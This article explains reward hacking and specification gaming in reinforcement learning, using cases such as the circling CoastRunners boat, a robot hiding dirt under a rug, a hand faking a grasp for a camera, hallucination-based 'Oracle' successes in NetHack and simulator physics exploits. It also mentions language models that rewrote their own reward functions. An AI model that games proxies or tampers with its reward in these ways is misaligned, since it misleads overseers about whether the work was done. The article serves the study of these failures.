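# Reward hacking through physically impossible or pointless behaviour in reinforcement learning, and what it shows about real-world use

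## Reward, return and the gap between score and purpose

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Sometimes the agent collects a great deal of reward while failing at the job its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Many of the best-known cases are absurd. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circles a lagoon for ever, hitting the same targets, and never finishes the race. Reinforcement learning also has serious uses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, mentions datacentres, chip design and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. The boat's behaviour is harmless, and it is not obvious what, if anything, it implies about a reactor.

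### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels on a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a next state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The transition model is the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action. The policy is close to random at the start of training, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Training is in effect a search through possible policies for one that scores well.

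"Scores well" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that an agent with a small γ concentrates on immediate rewards, and that future rewards matter more as γ increases. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

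This arithmetic explains some strange behaviour. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that finishing a task gives 100 points once, after 200 steps. At the start, that reward is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13. A policy that never finishes but collects one point on every step is worth 100, so an algorithm that maximises return should learn that policy instead.

Learning of this kind often takes millions of steps, which is one reason it usually happens in a simulator. Dharna and colleagues note that games are cheap to run and can often go faster than real time. Safety is another reason. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the worst that can happen in simulation is that somebody has to stop and restart the program, whereas a physical robot can break its own hardware or injure a person nearby. But the simulator's transition model is only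 an approximation, written by programmers or learned from data by another program, and the policy adapts to that approximation, including its faults. The difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the real system is called the reality gap.

### A score in place of a purpose

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the proxy reward is the stand-in that the agent trains on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with opaque material.

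Ten years later, Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot that covered up dirt. Its world is a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin one unit at a time, or lay a rug over the dirt in its cell. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that are empty or covered. The true reward is one point for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

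Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. They ended with almost the same proxy reward, 24.0 for the policy that covered dirt and 23.9 for the one that carried it to the bin, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. Osei then trained a neural network on the proxy, with some extra guidance to help it find the dirt and the bin. After 500 training episodes of 40 steps each, the final policy used the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin, scoring 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

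Twenty cells are clean before the robot moves, so a robot that stood still would score 20, and 23 out of a possible 24 is less impressive than it sounds. Osei also built the gap on purpose and trained on one fixed layout, so the experiment shows how a robot can come to exploit such a gap, but not how often designers leave one by accident. Covering dirt takes one action, which the robot soon finds by random trial. Disposal takes a chain of actions (reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin, put it down) and scores no higher.

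In the 25-cell world the designer could have rewarded disposal itself, but elsewhere the true objective is often impractical to reward directly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise; engineers who care about the well-being of a recommender system's users end up measuring clicks or watch-time. Other objectives are easy to recognise but so rarely achieved by chance that a reward for success alone gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. Designers then add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. These can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, but they can also change which policy is best unless the designer chooses their form carefully. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

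A reward is ill-posed when maximising it does not achieve the true objective, and a designer can make this mistake in several ways. The simplest is to leave out an aim. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward does not take the vase into account. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but can hardly add one for everything else the robot might damage.

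A reward can also include every aim but weigh them wrongly. Pan and colleagues imagine a traffic system that should keep commutes short and acceleration gentle, the latter to limit carbon emissions. If the reward gives acceleration too little weight, the policy will shorten commutes but increase emissions. They distinguish this from measuring the right aim with the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. They also distinguish it from measuring over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

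An unstated assumption about the environment is harder to spot. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the training environment as part of the task's specification, alongside the reward. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. Designers don't write such assumptions down, mostly because they don't think of them. Dharna and colleagues distinguish between flawed rewards, which should be replaced, and loosely constrained environments, which should be repaired. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly define the task.

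In these cases the agent breaks no rule it was given. Words like "cheating" and "exploiting" can mislead, because they suggest a player who understands the game and flouts its rules. Human players have common sense and physical intuition, so they respect many limits that no programmer coded, while the agent, as Dharna and colleagues put it, is "bound only by what is actually implemented". Krakovna and colleagues likewise place the fault in the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that for a researcher who only wants to test algorithms, finding a loophole is even a good sign, since it takes a capable search. The same kind of search produced Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. Whether a surprise is welcome depends on what the designer wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate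 the welcome ones from the unwelcome.

### What "nonsensical" covers

People call several quite different things nonsensical, and they have different consequences outside the laboratory.

Some of the behaviour is physically possible but pointless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and whose reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead. A real robot arm given the same reward could do the same, just as a real boat could circle a lagoon. The behaviour doesn't depend on a fault in the simulator, so more accurate physics would not prevent it.

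Other behaviour could not occur outside the simulator. A physics exploit earns reward only because the simulator computes motion wrongly or leaves something out. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents learned to "surf" across the floor on top of boxes because the software let them apply a force to themselves whether or not they touched the ground. A real machine could run a policy that depends on this motion, but the policy would fail because the machine could not reproduce the motion.

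Krakovna and colleagues argue that physics exploits are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. In their view, the bug is incidental and the underlying problem is a false assumption open to exploitation. The designers of a real traffic system might assume, for example, that its routing software contains no errors. The argument is reasonable, but the traffic system is hypothetical. It shows how the same kind of mistake could arise elsewhere but is not evidence of how often it does.

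In other cases, an agent is recorded as succeeding when it has not. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated robot hand from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Every movement was physically possible, but the person's judgement was wrong. The researchers added visual cues to help the person judge depth. Osei's rug is another example of a false success. This kind of failure can also occur in the real world wherever success is judged by a similar sensor or a similarly placed observer, and a more accurate transition model does not prevent it.

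A case can have both faults. For example, a software glitch can create a false record by means that are impossible in reality.

### Hacking, tampering and misgeneralised goals

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when an agent scores well on the proxy reward but poorly on the true one. Theorists also call a proxy "hackable" if it ever ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward. Two related failures are easy to confuse with reward hacking.

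Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes or records the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) include both altering the program that computes the reward and corrupting its input, but exclude merely gaming a reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward hacker to a company that finds a loophole in the tax code, and a tamperer to one that tries to influence the legal process itself. Leike and colleagues argue that gaming calls for a more accurate reward, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware.

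Specification gaming is hard to distinguish from tampering when the behaviour affects what a sensor can detect. Covering dirt with a rug leaves the reward program unchanged but deprives it of information, so it could fall under Everitt and colleagues' second heading, although Osei calls it specification gaming. A robot that disabled its own camera would be a clearer case of tampering.

Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their day were mostly incapable of serious tampering. There is now some evidence of such tampering in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions, at a rate below one per cent. That sequence of training may not arise naturally.

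Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, because the reward is correct. The agent learns a goal that matches the reward throughout training but not afterwards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, so following the bot earned reward. The researchers then substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed it, competently avoiding obstacles while accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

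This differs from reward hacking, which produces a misleadingly high score, because the sphere-visiting agent's score was low and accurately reflected its failure. It also differs from incompetence, which the agent showed when the researchers flipped its view upside down: it got stuck near the edge of the map and pursued nothing in particular. Shah and colleagues' definition therefore requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, a condition missing from an earlier definition by Di Langosco and colleagues. It does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

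Authors use different terms, and much of the disagreement is over whether reward hacking includes tampering. Amodei and colleagues include it, since they introduced reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, an older word for an agent seizing control of its own reward signal. Leike and colleagues also use reward hacking as the umbrella term, and call the kind without tampering "reward gaming". Krakovna and colleagues discuss tampering as one of the challenges in solving specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classes tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, because the designers meant the agent to learn human goals and it instead learned that seizing the reward mechanism would bring more reward.

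The term "specification gaming" is also used inconsistently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives it as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside tampering and wireheading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what they do once in use. A count of incidents under either name may therefore include cases that another author would leave out.

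## Reports from games: reward collected in circles or for events that never happened

The example of the boat circling a lagoon comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was then using its Universe software to train agents on existing games, and had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect how well the agent raced.

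The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, timing its laps to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. OpenAI does not give the number of training runs, or say whether the human players were trying to score points or to win the race. If they were trying to win, the 20 per cent gap shows how poorly the score measured racing and is little evidence of the agent's skill.

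### The arithmetic of a loop

An invented race shows when circling is worth more than finishing. Finishing earns 100 points once, at step 50, and ends the episode. A loop near the start earns 3 points every 5 steps for as long as the agent keeps circling. With discount factor γ, finishing is worth 100γ⁵⁰ at the start of the episode, and circling forever is worth 3γ⁵ + 3γ¹⁰ + 3γ¹⁵ + … = 3γ⁵/(1 − γ⁵).

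| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing | Return from circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 58.2 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 598 |

In this race, finishing is worth more than looping only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.961 and 0.991. At 0.99, finishing is worth slightly more. At 0.999, rewards hundreds of steps away keep most of their value, and the loop is worth six times as much as the finish. The loop is also worth more at 0.95, because the finish is too far away to count for much, so a more short-sighted agent is not always safer.

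Increasing the prize for finishing is only a limited fix. At a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the prize would have to be about 629 points instead of 100 for finishing to beat circling, and the required prize grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The agent can keep earning points by circling only because the targets respawn. Giving points for collecting items along a path seems a sensible way to get an agent to follow the path only if the items don't respawn. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon, but they report no run on such a track.

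### Paying for progress

The reward that the agent exploited in CoastRunners was already part of the game, but Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) added theirs themselves in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they added a shaping reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, gaining reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable, so it helped the agent balance too.

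The same asymmetry appeared two decades later in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing the enemy's hit points or shields, but units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these units and instead repeatedly let their shields recover and damaged them again.

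In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the same score can lead agents to fail in opposite ways. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface, which happens so rarely that researchers usually train on the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports that an agent trained on the score went down the dungeon too fast, because it earned points for reaching new levels and for the gold it found there, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. So even a designer who knows that a proxy is flawed may not know which way the agent will go wrong.

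In some loops, the agent barely moves. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, where the first large reward can be tens of thousands of actions away. To encourage exploration, Whidden stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever a new screen did not closely match any of them. The agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

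Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because a television showing random static would hold such an agent's attention indefinitely. An agent that received descriptions such as "flowers here" instead of pixels would have avoided this problem, but Dharna and colleagues suspect it might find another endless source of novelty in the descriptions.

### A bonus that cancels

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to the form of the bonus, and worked out a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

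F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonus is the rise in potential. The bicycle loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding towards it, so a full circle earns no net bonus.

Klassen (2016) works through an undiscounted example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper of that name. A bicycle can move back and forth along a row of four positions, losing 1 point per step, and earns 100 points for reaching the goal beyond the last position. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward along the row, with no penalty for a step back. One step forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat the pair until it has collected more than the goal is worth. Klassen then gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now carries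 a penalty of 3, so the pair loses 2 points overall and the bicycle does better to head for the goal.

With discounting, the cancellation is less obvious. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. A policy that circles for ever therefore gets the same total bonus as one that heads for the goal, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is better. Where an episode can end, the designer should give the final state a potential of zero, because otherwise the total bonus would depend on when and where the agent finished.

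Klassen proves the same thing by looking at single actions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change other than shaping or rescaling the whole reward may make a worse policy optimal.

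The shield exploit fits this analysis. A potential based on the enemy's remaining strength would have subtracted points whenever a shield recovered, so the agent would have gained nothing by wearing the same shield down twice.

But potential-based shaping cannot fix a bad underlying reward. The bonus never changes which policies are best, even if the best one is to circle a lagoon. It therefore matters where the boat's points came from, and accounts differ. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward for hitting green blocks, which changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. According to OpenAI, they were the game's own score. If so, adding a potential-based bonus would have left circling as attractive as before, and the researchers needed a different underlying reward, such as one for finishing.

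The theorem is also about the best policy, which a training run may never find. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts from suitably different estimates of how good each action is. A good potential speeds up learning, while a poor one slows it by sending the agent to explore the wrong places. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true long-run value of each state, but the agent is trying to learn that value, so designers have to approximate it. In a grid where each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, for example, a reasonable guess is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

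### Successes that did not happen

A designer could avoid shaping rewards and reward only the final result. The researchers did this in some of the StarCraft experiments, and rewards rose as if the agents were learning to win battles. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that when the team looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over and did the fighting. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer stepped in.

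The reward was accurate in that case, since the agents really did win the battles. The mistake was inferring that they had learned to fight, and someone had to watch them to discover it because the rising rewards would not have exposed it.

Human feedback might prevent some of this behaviour, but it can also reward it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles, which is plausible because anyone can see that the boat is not racing. But the simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object was trained with this kind of feedback. From time to time, a person compared two video clips of the agent and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the program inferred a reward from these choices. The person chose clips in which the hand seemed to be grasping the object, and hovering is much easier to learn than grasping.

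In a NetHack experiment, a few lines of code contained a similar mistake. Klissarov and colleagues wanted a better guide to exploration than the game score. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays when something happens, such as the killing of a monster, and asked which it preferred. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train agents, sometimes together with a reward for a particular task. To discourage loops, they reduced the reward for a message the more often it had already appeared in an episode. An agent trained on the learned reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself.

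The hardest of their tasks gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts when given both the learned reward and the task reward. Dharna and colleagues, who later got the story from the researchers, put the figure at 40 per cent.

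The agent stayed on the first level instead of making the journey, and hunted for a yellow mould, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. While the player's character hallucinates, the game keeps changing every monster's appearance at random. Often, one eventually looked like the Oracle. The task's code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a success.

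Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Their learned reward mostly produced sensible play on its own, and the failure arose when they combined it with the task reward. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick in the same environment. The researchers suspect theirs did because it explored better and so reached rarer parts of the game. If they are right, years of use by weaker agents are poor evidence that an environment has no loopholes.

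OpenAI trained a model to imitate people in online videos of Minecraft, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with rewards for obtaining particular items. A player who clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment can make the item appear there without crafting it. The player can't use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect phantom crafting tables this way. It needed a real table to make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the simplest tools, so it got no further. A version of the model that had specialised in the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck this way. The researchers attribute this to its stronger tendency to make basic tools properly.

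The phantom table earned the agent less proxy reward than a real one could, because an agent with a real table can go on to earn the rewards for better tools and rarer materials. Dharna and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to do this will abandon the glitch. But the boat's loop earned more reward than racing could, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the boat circle more efficiently. Better learning would therefore stop the first case of reward hacking but reinforce the second. Predicting which will happen requires knowing the highest proxy return that playing as intended could reach, and case reports seldom give this figure.

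### How far to trust the stories

A case report shows that a failure is possible, which is sometimes enough. For example, one boat that collects reward by going in circles disproves the assumption that the score in a racing game must measure racing. But case reports don't show how often such failures happen, because of the way people collect the reports.

The best-known list began in 2018, when Victoria Krakovna merged several existing lists and invited additions through an online form. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. By 2020 the list had around 60 examples. Dharna and colleagues asked publicly for "any stories" in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe, and wrote directly to researchers who had told them such stories before. Neither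 project collected the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so their cases can't be used to calculate how often such behaviour occurs. Some of the 26 accounts from Dharna and colleagues are not failures, including AlphaGo's Move 37 and a discovery in quantum optics.

The published cases could make reward hacking look stranger than it usually is, but also rarer. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that experts typically design dense rewards, which give frequent feedback, by ad hoc trial and error. Presumably, some of the rewards they discard failed because an agent exploited them in ways too dull for anyone to write up.

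Details also change when people retell these stories. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, classes the CoastRunners case as a failure after deployment, although the agent was playing a game in an internal benchmark. A summary in a copy of the database's entry, *Incident 65*, describes CoastRunners, a boat racing game, as "a plane racing game" in which the AI flew in circles around an island.

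Dharna and colleagues aimed to record such stories more reliably. They count 16 of their 26 accounts as new. These come from the scientists involved, though several add first-hand details to a case that was already public. The other ten come from public sources such as papers, blog posts and interviews, and the team sometimes asked the original researchers to clarify a point. The team also marks direct quotations, lists the source of each account, and promised contributors a chance to read the text before publication.

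These checks should catch many garbled retellings, but they depend on what researchers remember and choose to say about their own work. Dharna and colleagues do not report rerunning any of the experiments. The checks also missed at least one error. The collection calls CoastRunners an Atari game and places it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for research, but OpenAI ran it as a web game through Universe.

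## Reports from physics simulators: reward for impossible motion

The targets in CoastRunners respawn because a programmer decided that they should. A physics simulator should involve fewer such decisions, since its bodies are meant to move as real ones do, but it can only approximate continuous motion. It calculates where everything is at one moment, then estimates where everything will be slightly later. If a behaviour makes these estimates inaccurate in a way that earns more reward, a learning algorithm will tend to find it.

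### One time step

A simulator's physics engine computes how bodies move. A simple engine begins each time step by adding up the forces on each body, such as gravity, friction and the torques that the policy applies at the joints. An agent can exploit any force that the programmer allowed in situations where it could not occur in reality. It can also exploit the arithmetic, because a computer stores each number in limited memory, and a force too large to store may turn into a different number.

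The engine then divides the force on each body by its mass to get its acceleration, which it integrates to estimate the body's velocity and position a short time Δt later. Real forces change during that time, but a simple engine treats them as constant. The resulting error is largest when forces change quickly, and it can add energy that has no physical source.

The engine then detects contacts by checking for bodies that overlap, and a simple engine checks only once per step. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second moves 10 cm in a 0.01-second step, so it can end a step deep inside the floor or pass through a thin wall without overlapping it at any check.

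When bodies overlap, the engine applies contact forces to push them apart, and in a simple engine a deeper overlap produces a harder push. An agent that sinks into the floor may therefore be launched upward without jumping.

Shorter time steps reduce these errors but need more computation, as Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepMind Control Suite*, so designers must trade speed for stability. The paper adds that learning agents are good at finding instabilities. Some researchers call this Sims' Law, after Karl Sims, who warned in 1994 that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". "Inevitably" is too strong, since a search can miss a bug, but even a small leak can greatly increase an agent's reward.

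### Energy from nowhere

The simplest integration rule, explicit Euler, computes the new position from the old velocity and the new velocity from the old position. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, which ought to swing for ever with the same energy. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and ω (omega) its natural frequency in radians per second. The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x, so one step produces

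x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². When the new values go into this expression, the terms −2ω²xvΔt and +2ω²xvΔt cancel, which leaves

v′² + ω²x′² = (v² + ω²x²)(1 + ω²Δt²)

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², regardless of the weight's position or speed. With ω = 10 per second and Δt = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step. Over 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds, it grows by a factor of about 21,000.

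With time steps a tenth as long, the energy grows only 2.7-fold in the same ten seconds. At the original time step, the energy of a spring that oscillates twice as fast grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷. An agent rewarded for speed may therefore benefit from shaking something quickly.

A small change to the rule, called semi-implicit Euler, removes this growth by updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to compute the position. In the same example, the energy varies by about 5 per cent either way but does not build up. According to Tassa and colleagues, semi-implicit Euler is the default in MuJoCo, an engine popular in reinforcement-learning research.

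A simulated body can gain energy from a contact that is too stiff for the time step. Suppose, ignoring gravity, that the floor acts like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, and that a 1 kg body is just touching it while moving down at 10 metres per second. There is no overlap yet, so there is no contact force, and the body sinks 0.1 metres in one step of 0.01 seconds. The engine then detects the overlap and applies a force of 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 newtons. Over the next step, this force changes the body's velocity by 100 metres per second, so the body leaves the floor at 90 metres per second. Its kinetic energy has risen from 50 joules to 4,050.

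A real spring of that stiffness would stop the body after about 3 cm and throw it back at 10 metres per second. The whole bounce would take about a hundredth of a second, which is a single time step, so the engine cannot track the motion within it. The simulated result also depends on the body's height when the step begins. From 5 cm above the floor, the body sinks 5 cm and leaves at 40 metres per second, but from 8 cm it sinks 2 cm and leaves at the correct 10. A policy that controls when its foot lands can learn to time the landing for the most reward.

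Both examples are simplified. Modern engines usually compute contact forces to limit overlap, and many add damping or take several short steps for each action of the policy. These measures make large errors rarer, but a search that tries millions of movements can still find them.

### Evolved creatures

Many of the early reports come from digital evolution, in which a program scores a population of candidate designs with a fitness function and copies the best ones with random changes. Digital evolution is not reinforcement learning, but its fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a "greatest hits" collection of 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions.

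Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that controlled them. When Sims evolved them to swim, some twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator used the simple Euler method, and its errors on this fast motion pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring example suggests why twitching worked, although a swimming creature is more complicated than a spring. Other creatures, which were supposed to jump, knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims patched the faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

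In a later project, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from cells. To save computation, the simulator took shorter time steps for robots with many cells and longer ones for robots with few. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground and the engine pushed them out again, which made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

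Patching a simulator does not always stop a search from exploiting it. William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The objective was sound, and the physicists had vetted their model of the forces between atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists ruled that out, the next results broke another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

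### The aircraft that felt no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, another contributor to the collection, tried to evolve a program for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. A landing aircraft hooks on to a cable that runs to two drums, and the program controls the braking pressure on the drums. The program had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

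The programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the simulator to store. According to Lehman and colleagues, the number rolled over to zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. They call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, while integers roll over, so the exact fault is uncertain. They don't mention a fix, but say the episode helped inspire the use of evolution to search for software bugs.

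The policy would have been disastrous on a real carrier. Most physics exploits fail harmlessly outside the simulator because the trick does nothing there. Here the recorded force of zero was impossible, but a real machine could try to carry out the command to brake with enormous force. Feldt looked for a fault because the scores were too good and came too soon, so a fault that produced believable scores might have escaped notice.

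### Surfing boxes and vanishing ramps

The box surfing mentioned in the first section comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of agents in a MuJoCo playground with walls, boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders received +1 on each time step when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but no reward depended on moving objects.

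The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million episodes, far more than a short trial would have run, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

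A person standing on a crate cannot move it across a room by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back on the person with equal force. In the playground, agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. By Baker and colleagues' explanation, the fault was in how they had defined movement, so a more accurate physics engine would have produced the same motion. Dharna and colleagues instead call it a bug in the physics simulator.

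The opposing team, the hiders, partly fixed the problem by learning to lock every box before building. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

Other tricks did depend on the engine's contact forces. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. According to a summary of OpenAI's post on the technology site Packt Hub, seekers could also launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI's post says that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. This claim comes from experience building such environments, and the post gives no count.

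One exploit used only ordinary physics. In early versions, the ground had no edge, and hiders learned to pick up an object to hide behind and run away with it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would then always win, but Packt Hub's summary says that this happened only in rare cases. The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

### The cheetah that broke MuJoCo

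Box surfing took hundreds of millions of episodes, but a better-tuned algorithm can find a fault with much less experience. HalfCheetah is a standard test in which a flat, two-legged robot should run forward as fast as possible. The environment's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, gives the reward for each action as

r = Δx/Δt − 0.1‖a‖²

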